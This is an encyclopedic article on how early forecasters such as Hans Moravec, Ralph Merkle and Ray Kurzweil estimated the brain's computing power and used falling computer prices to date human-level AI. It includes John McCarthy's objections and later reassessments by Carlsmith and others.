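# Early forecasters who expected computing power to produce machine intelligence

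## How computing power and the brain are compared

From the 1970s on, a few researchers and writers predicted that machines would become intelligent once computers were powerful enough, and several named a decade. They included Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University; the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil; and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. They were forecasting human-level AI, now often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do the range of mental tasks people do. The usual method was to estimate how much calculation a human brain performs, then extend the trend in computer prices to estimate when a computer that powerful would become affordable. Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does or can do, and brain-equivalent compute is the computer speed that would match a brain.

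### Necessity, sufficiency and pacing

These forecasts involve three claims that writers on both sides often treat as one. Necessity is the claim that intelligence needs a certain amount of compute, so no program, however clever, will produce it on a less powerful machine. Sufficiency is the claim that this amount is enough. Pacing is the claim that the date of intelligent machines follows the price of computing.

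Moravec argued as early as 1978 that machine intelligence requires a minimum amount of computing power. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he complained that AI researchers had settled on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary". In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, he described the opposing view of some colleagues, that the hardware was already good enough and only hard conceptual problems stood in the way. He allowed that this could seem plausible for reasoning but thought it preposterous for sensing, since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer built up to then.

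The claim that enough computing power is sufficient for machine intelligence has a weak and a strong version. The weak version says that a computer of a given speed could do what the brain does if somebody had the right program, so anyone who holds only this version needs a separate reason to expect the program. Carlsmith (2020) goes no further than the weak version in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough, but added that the software might be very hard to create. The strong version says that the program will more or less come with the computing power, because a simple learning method will find it. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's release of the language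 model GPT-3 in 2020, describes intelligence as simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." This claim allows forecasters to put dates on that arrival, based more on the price of computing than on the speed of the world's fastest machine. In a companion article of the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, but he saw no point in spending tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people are plentiful. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

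The computer scientist Ralph Merkle accepted much of this in 1989 but declined to give a date. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) expected hardware to overtake the brain soon, but called the software a major challenge and said only that people would eventually manage to write it. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* rejects the claims that more computing power is necessary and that it is sufficient. The file is dated May 1976 and is under the initials of John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory. It doubts that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but says that the computers of 1976 could probably reach it if someone programmed them well enough. These claims are consistent because, if ideas are what is missing, extra power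 will not supply them, and a modest machine may be enough once somebody has them.

The brain is better evidence that a given amount of computing power is enough for intelligence than that it is necessary. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge when the only one you know of is made of 100,000 bricks. You can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that you need that many, because a better engineer might manage with half. Similarly, a sound estimate of the brain's computing power gives an amount that would be enough in principle, but a forecaster who claims that smaller machines must fail needs another argument.

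Recent writers still conflate these claims. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025), who works on testing AI systems, credits Moravec with a "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie cites Moravec's observation that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware, and infers from the hardware due in the next few years that no plateau is near. The past pace of progress supports that inference only if more compute continues to be enough, which is a separate claim. The essay is also an admirer's retrospective, so it shows how people read Moravec now but is weak evidence of what he predicted.

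### Speed, totals and prices

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures the speed of a machine. The two are often confused because their abbreviations differ by only one letter. Earlier forecasters used MIPS, or million instructions per second. MIPS convert only roughly into FLOP/s because an instruction can be an addition, a comparison or the fetching of a number from memory.

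Neither unit measures everything a computer needs. Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation but lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the simulated connections, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith mentions the case as a warning, but assumes for his own estimates that memory and communication are adequate.

For modern AI, it is also essential to distinguish running compute, the calculation needed to operate a finished system, from training compute, the total calculation used beforehand to make it learn. By the figures that Carlsmith cites, ResNet-152, a network that recognises what is in a photograph, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. A V100, a graphics chip that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full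 speed, which chips seldom reach in practice, it would classify the image in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in about 28 hours.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are speeds, so they can be compared directly with the computing power needed to run a machine intelligence. Estimating the total computation needed for training requires multiplying that speed by a length of time, and it is debatable whether that should be a childhood, a working life or the whole of evolution. At least one of the older forecasters considered training. In 1998 Moravec expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to work through the training examples once. The makers would then copy the result into any number of cheaper machines.

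Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing. Forecasters relied on the loose sense. Moravec's curve of the MIPS that $1,000 would buy begins in 1900 with mechanical calculators, decades before there were any chips. He estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Ten doublings increase capacity about a thousandfold, which takes twenty years at the oldest of these rates and ten at the newest.

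### Written rules and learned networks

When Moravec began, most AI researchers practised what is now called symbolic AI. They wrote facts and rules in a formal language, and the program drew conclusions by logic or searched for steps that led to a goal. When such a program fails, it is natural to conclude that it lacks a rule or needs a better way to represent knowledge, and a faster computer does not seem likely to help. This partly explains why talk of raw computing power met resistance. In a 1998 exchange with commentators, available on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site, Moravec wrote that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and McCarthy, three founders of this approach, and their followers "made a giant mistake" about how to achieve full intelligence.

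A neural network learns from examples. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes on the sum after a simple adjustment, such as turning negative values into zero. To teach a network to read handwritten digits, a programmer collects thousands of images together with the right answers. The training program feeds in an image and compares the network's output with the answer. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After many repetitions, the network can read digits by a method that nobody wrote down. Connectionism is the view that intelligence in general comes from such networks. Scaling means improving a learning system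 by giving it more compute, more data and more adjustable parameters, which in a network are mainly the weights.

Learning takes far more computation than following a few well-chosen rules, so the cases for learning and for computing power tend to support each other. Moravec gave the example of programs that read printed text. At the end of the 1980s, these programs ran on computers of about 10 MIPS, relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and learned very little. Programs on computers above 100 MIPS could learn an unusual typeface from samples, and the newest ones in 1998 learned entirely from samples.

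A forecaster could expect computing power to produce machine intelligence without believing in neural networks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not a neural network. It examined 200 million positions a second and scored them with functions that its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Moravec still counted it as support for his argument.

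### Two ways to estimate the brain

The more common method counts signals. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. To estimate the brain's speed in operations per second, forecasters multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that reach each one per second, then by the number of operations a computer needs to imitate the effect of one spike. Merkle took 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 spikes per second, and got 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second.

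Carlsmith used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a much lower rate, between one spike every ten seconds and one per second. He supported this rate with a calculation that neurons averaging 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. A spike slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse, and one addition can imitate that. He allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover complications and learning, and arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

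Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters. If a simulation must update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, it needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Scaling up one network that researchers trained to imitate a single neuron in detail would give about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Counting operations this way can also produce a figure that is far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the method to a computer chip, the V100. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that runs at about 10⁹ ticks per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip, and counted one operation per transistor per tick, would estimate its capacity at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the real figure.

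The other method takes a piece of nervous tissue whose function is understood, estimates how much compute a program needs to do the same job, and multiplies by how many times larger the brain is. The usual choice is the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion before passing signals to the brain. Merkle assumed that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries the result of about 100 additions, repeated 100 times a second, which makes 10¹⁰ additions per second for the retina. The brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many nerve cells, so he estimated 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second for the brain. Moravec's version came to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

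Scaling up from the retina avoids the question of what every synapse does, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina. The result also depends on how size is measured. Carlsmith found that the brain has one thousand to ten thousand times as many neurons as the retina and a hundred thousand to a million times as many synapses, so the choice of measure can change the estimate a thousandfold.

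Merkle used both methods in one short article, and the results differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. He attributed the gap to the units, since an addition takes more work than a single synapse operation. As a check, he divided the roughly 10 watts the brain has for useful work by the energy needed to send a nerve impulse one millimetre, which gave an upper limit of 2 × 10¹⁵ such steps per second. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

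Wide ranges like these have a limited effect on forecasts if the price of computing keeps falling exponentially. A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by a little over three years if computing power per dollar doubles annually, and by six or seven if it doubles every two years. A forecaster could therefore make such an error and still name roughly the right decade for the hardware. Carlsmith's whole range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ shifts the date by 13 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower.

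### What an old forecast needs before anyone can test it

A fair test of a forecast needs a dated text, a measurable quantity and a stated mechanism. Moravec's 1998 article has all three for hardware. The journal received it in December 1997. In it, Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, because the price of computing had long been falling and manufacturers had strong incentives to keep lowering it.

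The forecast of intelligence is harder to define. "Equivalent to the brain" could mean able to perform the same tasks, able to perform them in the same way as the brain, or within reach of some realistic training process. Carlsmith could not tell for certain which meaning Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind. His own definition was more specific than those of most early forecasters because it named tasks with time limits, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week.

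The mechanism matters because a forecaster can get the date right for the wrong reason. If someone expected hand-written programs to become intelligent on fast machines, and learned networks did so in the same year, the forecaster was partly lucky. People can also test a mechanism before the predicted date. If computing power sets the pace of progress, the branches of AI with the biggest computers should advance first. Moravec pointed to chess, for which IBM and other manufacturers had provided machines, while most AI researchers had far less computing power.

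Forecasts tend to look better in memory and summary than in the original dated text. In 2020 Gwern reported that pioneers like Moravec had expected affordable compute for insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s, and judged that these forecasts were holding up. Gwern may have been referring to other writings, but in his 1998 article Moravec credited a robot vehicle of the time with the mental power of a housefly and expected the 2020s to bring hardware that matched a human being.

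## 1950 to 1979: Moravec's case for raw computing power

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person so well that, after five minutes of typed questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human. He thought that computers were already fast enough, but that they would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits. This was half the content of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a hundred times what he considered readily practicable in 1950.

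Turing reached the storage figure by judgement. Estimates for the brain ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he inclined to the lower ones. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this store and that most of it probably held visual impressions, so a machine could play the game with less. On speed, he noted that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. This comparison of single parts leaves out the billions of cells working at the same time in a brain, which Moravec would later count. Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to finish the job. He therefore suggested writing a simpler program, like the mind of a child, and teaching it.

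In 1965 the statistician Irving John Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses any person at intellectual work, and he expected it to be the last invention people would need to make, since it would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, a statement cited by Open Philanthropy (2016). Moravec was McCarthy's opponent on this question, so his statement is weak evidence of what McCarthy expected. By 1975 McCarthy was certainly more cautious. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), a memo from his files about US defence funding for AI, says that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme likely to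 produce it by a given time. McCarthy considered this as difficult as designing the DNA of an artificial animal that would have specified properties and breed true. He treated vision as a separate scientific problem, and thought nobody could yet promise that a programme would match the sight of a human or even another primate.

Moravec was McCarthy's student at Stanford and worked on computer vision. He attributed the same disappointing results to a lack of computing power.

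### Evolution, flight and rockets

Moravec (1976) began *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* with evidence that intelligence had evolved along several separate lines, which suggested to him that it might be easier to build than people assumed. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves, yet octopuses evolved large brains and eyes that form images. In a film by Jacques Cousteau, an octopus repeatedly probed a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, returning to its lair each time, and finally gripped the bowl with three arms and pulled the cork with another. Most birds do better than all mammals except the higher primates at some demanding kinds of learning, and they use brain regions that mammals lack.

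He also made an argument about the effort that design requires. A designer looking for the best arrangement of a set of components may have to examine a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. Working in stages takes much less effort, but the product uses more components than it needs. Thirty yes-or-no choices taken together give about a billion combinations, while three groups of ten, settled one group at a time, give only about 3,000. Moravec thought that evolution and engineers both worked in stages, which suggests that the first intelligent machine would need more hardware than the best possible one.

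Moravec compared AI to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people found it "heartbreakingly difficult" as long as their engines were too weak for their weight. With enough power, he wrote, a shingle will fly, and designers can best refine the theory of lift and turbulence after they have flown some poor aeroplanes. He argued that AI researchers lacked computing power, so they spent their time looking for efficient methods, even where they had no evidence that any existed. On faster machines they could try several inefficient methods, compare the results and improve the best. The improved programs would then help with further programming.

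Moravec ended the essay with a section titled "Bombast", in which he accused his field of ignoring its lack of computing power. Early researchers had often suspected their computers were too small. He thought their successors had dropped the subject out of wishful thinking and fear that funders would think AI impractical. He also blamed snobbery, since many leading figures wanted to treat AI like theoretical physics and discover laws of intelligence before building machines. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building anything.

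Moravec was writing a program to steer a camera-equipped vehicle around obstacles, and in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* he described how limited computing power slowed his work. The program needed several minutes for each image, although he had written it to compute only what it had to. He often had to process tens of images to learn whether a change had helped, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower, so that a single trial took days or weeks. Others, such as taking pictures at intervals shorter than two feet, required hardly any new programming and were almost certain to help, but he lacked the computing time.

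### Two measurements of the gap

Moravec made two estimates of how far computers fell short of the brain, the first based on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million pixels. Cells near the retina perform simple operations on the whole picture, such as detecting edges or motion, and the cells for each operation occupy a thin layer. The visual part of the cortex is about a thousand times as thick as that layer, so he assumed that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second. By this estimate, the visual system performs 10,000 simple operations on million-pixel pictures every second.

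Moravec compared this with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which had cost about half a million dollars when new. A tightly written program took at least 10 seconds to perform one simple operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, subtracting from each pixel the average brightness of its surroundings. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. The computer was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million. He then reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program can skip parts of a picture that do not matter.

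For the second estimate he invented a measure of computing that does not depend on the task. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, its "compute power" in bits per second is

CP = log₂ N / t.

In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ accumulators (the registers that hold numbers during a calculation) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. These 2²⁷ possibilities amount to 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many different sequences of instructions lead to the same state because their order makes no difference, so Moravec lowered the figure to 8.5 million.

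For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of them either firing or silent and free to change every millisecond. The brain can then reach 2 to the power of 40 billion states in a millisecond, which gives

CP = 40 × 10⁹ bits / 10⁻³ seconds = 40 × 10¹² bits per second.

Moravec called this about a million times the maximum power of the PDP-10. The ratio is 1.5 million with the uncorrected figure for the computer and 4.7 million with the corrected one.

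The rough agreement between the two estimates is less impressive than it looks, because the second one measures the brain by its components and the computer by its instructions. When Moravec measured both by their components, a processor of 100,000 devices that can each switch every 100 nanoseconds had a potential 10¹² bits per second, only 40 times less than his figure for the brain. He explained that most of the millionfold gap came from making the computer general-purpose. Somebody could in principle rewire the components for each new task, but that would take far longer than writing a program. The factor of a million therefore compares the brain with a computer that people can conveniently program.

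The formula also gives high scores to unpredictable behaviour, so a device that produced pure noise would score as well as a brain with the same number of parts. Moravec partly recognised this when he wrote that the amount of computing a device does is "in the mind of the beholder". His estimate for vision is better supported because it starts from a job that both the eye and the computer can do. Its weak point is the assumption that the visual cortex, throughout its thickness, works as intensively as the retina. In the 1980s he made a more careful estimate, again using the retina.

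### A million dollars in ten years

To estimate when computers would close the gap, Moravec plotted the price of electronic components. A transistor cost about $100 around 1950 and $1 in 1960, and by 1975 one bit of memory cost a tenth of a cent, a 100,000-fold fall in 25 years, or tenfold every five years. He noticed that prices fell faster when a mass market opened, as one had for transistor radios in the early 1960s, and thought that pocket calculators, digital watches and household appliances were about to create one for processors. He therefore expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and the usual tenfold in the five after that, a thousandfold altogether.

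A small processor, the LSI-11, sold for under $500 in large quantities, and another $500 bought enough memory to make a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. Moravec estimated that a million of these machines would match a brain and would cost a billion dollars in 1976. He expected the price to fall a thousandfold, to a million dollars, by 1986. That figure depended on an unusual drop he expected at the start. If prices had kept falling tenfold every five years, the cost would have been $10 million in 1986 and a million dollars in 1991.

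A million separate small computers would be of little use, so Moravec spent much of the essay on how to connect them. He adapted a network design by K. E. Batcher that sorts numbers. Each processor sends a message with a destination and a priority, the network sorts the messages by both, and every processor receives the most urgent message addressed to it. The network circuitry per processor grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers* that even a network for a million processors would cost no more than the processors.

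Moravec's plans for software were much less definite. He outlined versions of the programming languages Lisp and Algol that would run on many processors at once, and called the outlines "only partly baked". He thought high-level languages were probably the quickest route to human equivalence. People would still write the programs, with increasing help from the machines. His plan did not include large networks that learn from examples, the kind of AI system that later benefited most from computing power.

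In *Intelligent Machines*, which combined his earlier drafts, Moravec (1977) expected the means for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He was more explicit in *Today's Computers* that his forecast depended on software. If software development kept pace with hardware, he wrote, machines able to think as well as humans would begin to appear in ten years, and after another 15 they would cost no more than a pocket calculator. His only reason for expecting software to keep pace was that big computers are a great help to programmers.

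### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy answered the first version within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that more computing power was necessary, or that even a billion times as much would be sufficient. He was more confident that existing computers were powerful enough for intelligence than for vision, where he said only that they could "perhaps" reach the human level. Still, he shared Moravec's general optimism and conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase Moravec asked for.

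Several of McCarthy's notes concern animals. He called it fallacious to argue for neural networks because animals have them, since designers can make things that could never evolve. He added that he might have misunderstood, and that Moravec was perhaps only comparing nerves with hormones as carriers of signals. The essay supports the second reading, since it makes the comparison with hormones and then proposes ordinary processors. McCarthy also observed that organisms had apparently remained very simple for most of evolution's two billion years. If anything, this helps Moravec's case, because it leaves less time for brains to evolve. McCarthy was blunter on two side issues. He thought humans probably are the most intelligent animals individually, which Moravec had doubted, and he called a speculation about battles of wits between sperm whales and squid "far out".

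McCarthy's most damaging note was about a sentence in which Moravec claimed that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the slowness of computers kept people from using them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to argue that anyone who knew a brute-force solution to vision could demonstrate it on one picture. If vision takes a thousand simple operations, and each takes 160 seconds on a PDP-10, the machine can process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. On the newer KL-10 model, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

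McCarthy was right about this. A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later, so the speed of the PDP-10 could not explain why nobody had shown such a program working on even one picture. Moravec softened some other claims in his later versions. In 1976 he wrote that the examples from nature gave confidence that people could build intelligence "in short order", and by 1977 he had changed this to a time similar to that of other technological achievements. But he kept the sentence about brute force unchanged in both *Intelligent Machines* and *Today's Computers*.

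Moravec's account of the robot vehicle offers a better defence. Nobody knew which thousand operations to use, and researchers would have to test many combinations on many pictures to find out. At 44 hours a picture, one test on thirty pictures would occupy a PDP-10 for almost two months. A computer might be fast enough to run the finished program but too slow to help researchers find it. McCarthy's test does not refute this version of the argument, which depends only on his concession about the shortest path.

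The two men also drew opposite lessons from computer chess. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open. Moravec listed this as progress and noted that the program ran on a machine about 20 times as fast as those previously used for chess. McCarthy (1978), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for an encyclopedia, called the win "not as good as it looks" for the same reason. The program examined hundreds of thousands of positions for each move, and he believed that playing like a champion with less computation would take new ideas. He concluded that human-level intelligence outside narrow domains would remain far off until somebody found a way to give programs a general view of the world.

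McCarthy held this view for the rest of his career. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He also stated the principle behind his view of chess, which was that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match people, its programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. This may be true, but wasteful programs could still come before efficient ones, as Moravec expected and as happened in chess.

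Nobody has produced human-level intelligence on anything like a PDP-10. McCarthy could still be right, because an efficient program may exist that nobody has found, but his claim was a poor guide to what research would need. A V100 graphics chip, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is very roughly a hundred million times as fast as the PDP-10, and developers have trained the leading AI systems on large numbers of such chips or better ones. Moravec was much closer on the need for more power in practice. McCarthy was right not to give a date, and his concession that the shortest path might include a vast increase in computing power has held up better than his main claim.

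### How the date moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (April 2004), Moravec recalled how his expectations had changed, though his account differs in places from what he wrote at the time. He recalled wanting in 1974 to connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. His 1976 essay instead bases its date on falling prices and puts the cost at a million dollars. By the end of the 1970s, he saw that no AI Apollo project was coming and moved the date by more than a decade.

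| Time of the estimate | Evidence | What he expected somebody to pay for | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Recalled in 2004 | An Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| 1976 | Essay of that year | A million-dollar machine | 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | Recalled in 2004 | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories received | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | Recalled in 2004 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |

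Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Moravec pushed his expected date for machine intelligence about forty years later. Most of the change came from assuming a smaller budget. He had first considered what a government could build, and later considered when an ordinary laboratory could afford the same computing power. He also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, from about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s, and later to 10¹⁴.

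In the same account, Moravec recalled that by the mid-1980s, workstations costing tens of thousands of dollars had the power of the million-dollar computers of the 1970s. The price had thus fallen by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred, well short of the factor of a thousand he had expected by 1986. A million such workstations would have cost tens of billions of dollars.

By 2004 at the latest, a million dollars could buy the computing power that Moravec had called human equivalence in 1976, but no machine had human-level intelligence. That year Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec's figure of a million PDP-10s, at roughly a million instructions per second each, comes to about one trillion. McCarthy had doubted that power would be enough, and he was right about the amount Moravec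 first named. Moravec could answer that his first estimate of the brain had been too low and that the big machines of 2004 were not available for robotics. The second answer fits his argument about experiments, which requires researchers to have fast computers of their own. He recalled that AI researchers had computers of about 1 MIPS from the mid-1950s until about 1990, so the falling price of computing had brought them cheaper machines but hardly any faster ones.

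## 1988 to 1998: Moravec's retina calculation and his dates

In the 1970s Moravec estimated the brain's power partly from how fast neurons can switch on and off. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) started instead from the retina, because he knew what it computes and had long worked on vision programs that do much the same. He kept this starting point for the next twenty years but changed how he scaled it up to a whole brain.

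### From the retina to the brain

The retina has about 100 million neurons, but only a million fibres run from it to the brain. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image and signals an edge, where brightness changes across the patch, or motion, where it changes over time. In his 1998 paper, Moravec assumed that the retina processes about ten images a second and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. This gives

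10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. This part of the estimate is fairly solid, since the program and the tissue do roughly the same job. Even so, Merkle assumed 100 repetitions a second instead of ten, so his figure for the retina was ten times as high.

In 1988 Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by 10,000 and put the whole brain at 10 trillion operations per second. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he equated this with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In 2004 he recalled that he had scaled by the number of neurons, but a simple count does not produce this result. In 1998 he gave the brain 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times as many as the retina, which would give one trillion operations per second. He may have assumed more neurons in 1988, or made some allowance for their size. Any such count is weak because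 it treats a small cell in the retina as equal to a large one elsewhere with thousands of synapses.

Moravec later said he switched to volume because brain neurons are larger. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so his new estimate was 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts as the retina. In 1998 he described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. In the 2008 version of his Scientific American article, *Rise of the Robots*, he described it as two centimetres across and counted only the tenth of a millimetre of its thickness that processes images. That layer weighs 0.02 grams, and the brain is 75,000 times as heavy. If he had counted the full thickness of this wider retina, the ratio would have been about 10,000, and the estimate for the brain would have been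 back at 10 trillion instructions per second.

Moravec had little evidence that the rest of the brain computes as intensively as the retina. He wrote in *ripples and puddles* that most of the brain was still a mystery but all its neurons seemed to work about as hard as those in the visual system. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called scaling up from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation" that would have to do until somebody found a better one.

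In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an online exchange with Robin Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is an unusually regular and highly optimised structure. It has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Sandberg preferred to compare neuron counts, and mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too low, when his counts make it ten to a hundred times too high. He also estimated 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure, by counting signals between the small columns of cells that make up the cortex.

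Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same amount of material and energy, so it should maximise computation for a given volume, whatever the number of cells. He admitted that the retina might do more computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, because it has to be thin and transparent, or less, because that requirement restricts its design. Although he had used a similar method in 1976, he rejected counting signals altogether: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

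Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. A chess program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to roughly 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher.

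Sejnowski and Churchland (1993), in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, estimated that a bee's brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, as much as Moravec had allowed for a human brain in 1988. Moravec's conversion gives a housefly 100 MIPS, 100,000 times less. He was estimating the computing power an efficient program would need to imitate the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. He accepted that 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron was probably too few to simulate the cell itself, so his estimate is too low if the details of individual neurons turn out to matter.

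### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By Moravec's account, many experienced AI researchers thought that fully intelligent machines were centuries away, since half a century of work had barely matched insects. He replied that for thirty of those years they had worked without faster computers. Computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but in AI the whole gain went into cheaper machines. In a summary of his next book, Moravec wrote that the field could afford computers costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s, all running at about 1 MIPS or somewhat less. Military funding had shrunk after the Vietnam War, and a growing number of research groups had to share what was left.

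By 1990 a personal computer with 1 MIPS cost $1,000. Nobody needed a cheaper machine, so researchers began to buy faster ones, and by 1998 they had about 500 MIPS each. Moravec thought this explained why machines had suddenly begun to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

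Moravec's own robots improved through both faster computers and better methods. In 1980 the Stanford Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres, using a 1 MIPS computer to locate a few dozen points in the room ahead. Twenty years later, his laboratory used a 1,000 MIPS computer and about the same number of camera views to build a detailed three-dimensional map with about 100,000 occupied cells. His group had found ways in 1992 to make such maps with a hundredth of the computation, so better methods contributed a factor of 100 on top of the factor of 1,000 from the faster computer.

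### Hanson's question

If computing power determines how fast AI advances, it matters whose computer is measured. Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's machine or the largest one that any researcher could use. If Moravec meant the typical machine, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. If he meant the largest, he needed to show that nobody in AI had had access to a fast one. Hanson believed that some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

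In 1992 Moravec programmed his robot's mapping system in half a dozen ways on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but the processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it. Two workstations like the one on his desk, which ran at 20 MIPS, could match that speed and were far more convenient. He said that other users had the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories stood mostly idle. AI researchers could not afford real supercomputers, almost all of which were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes.

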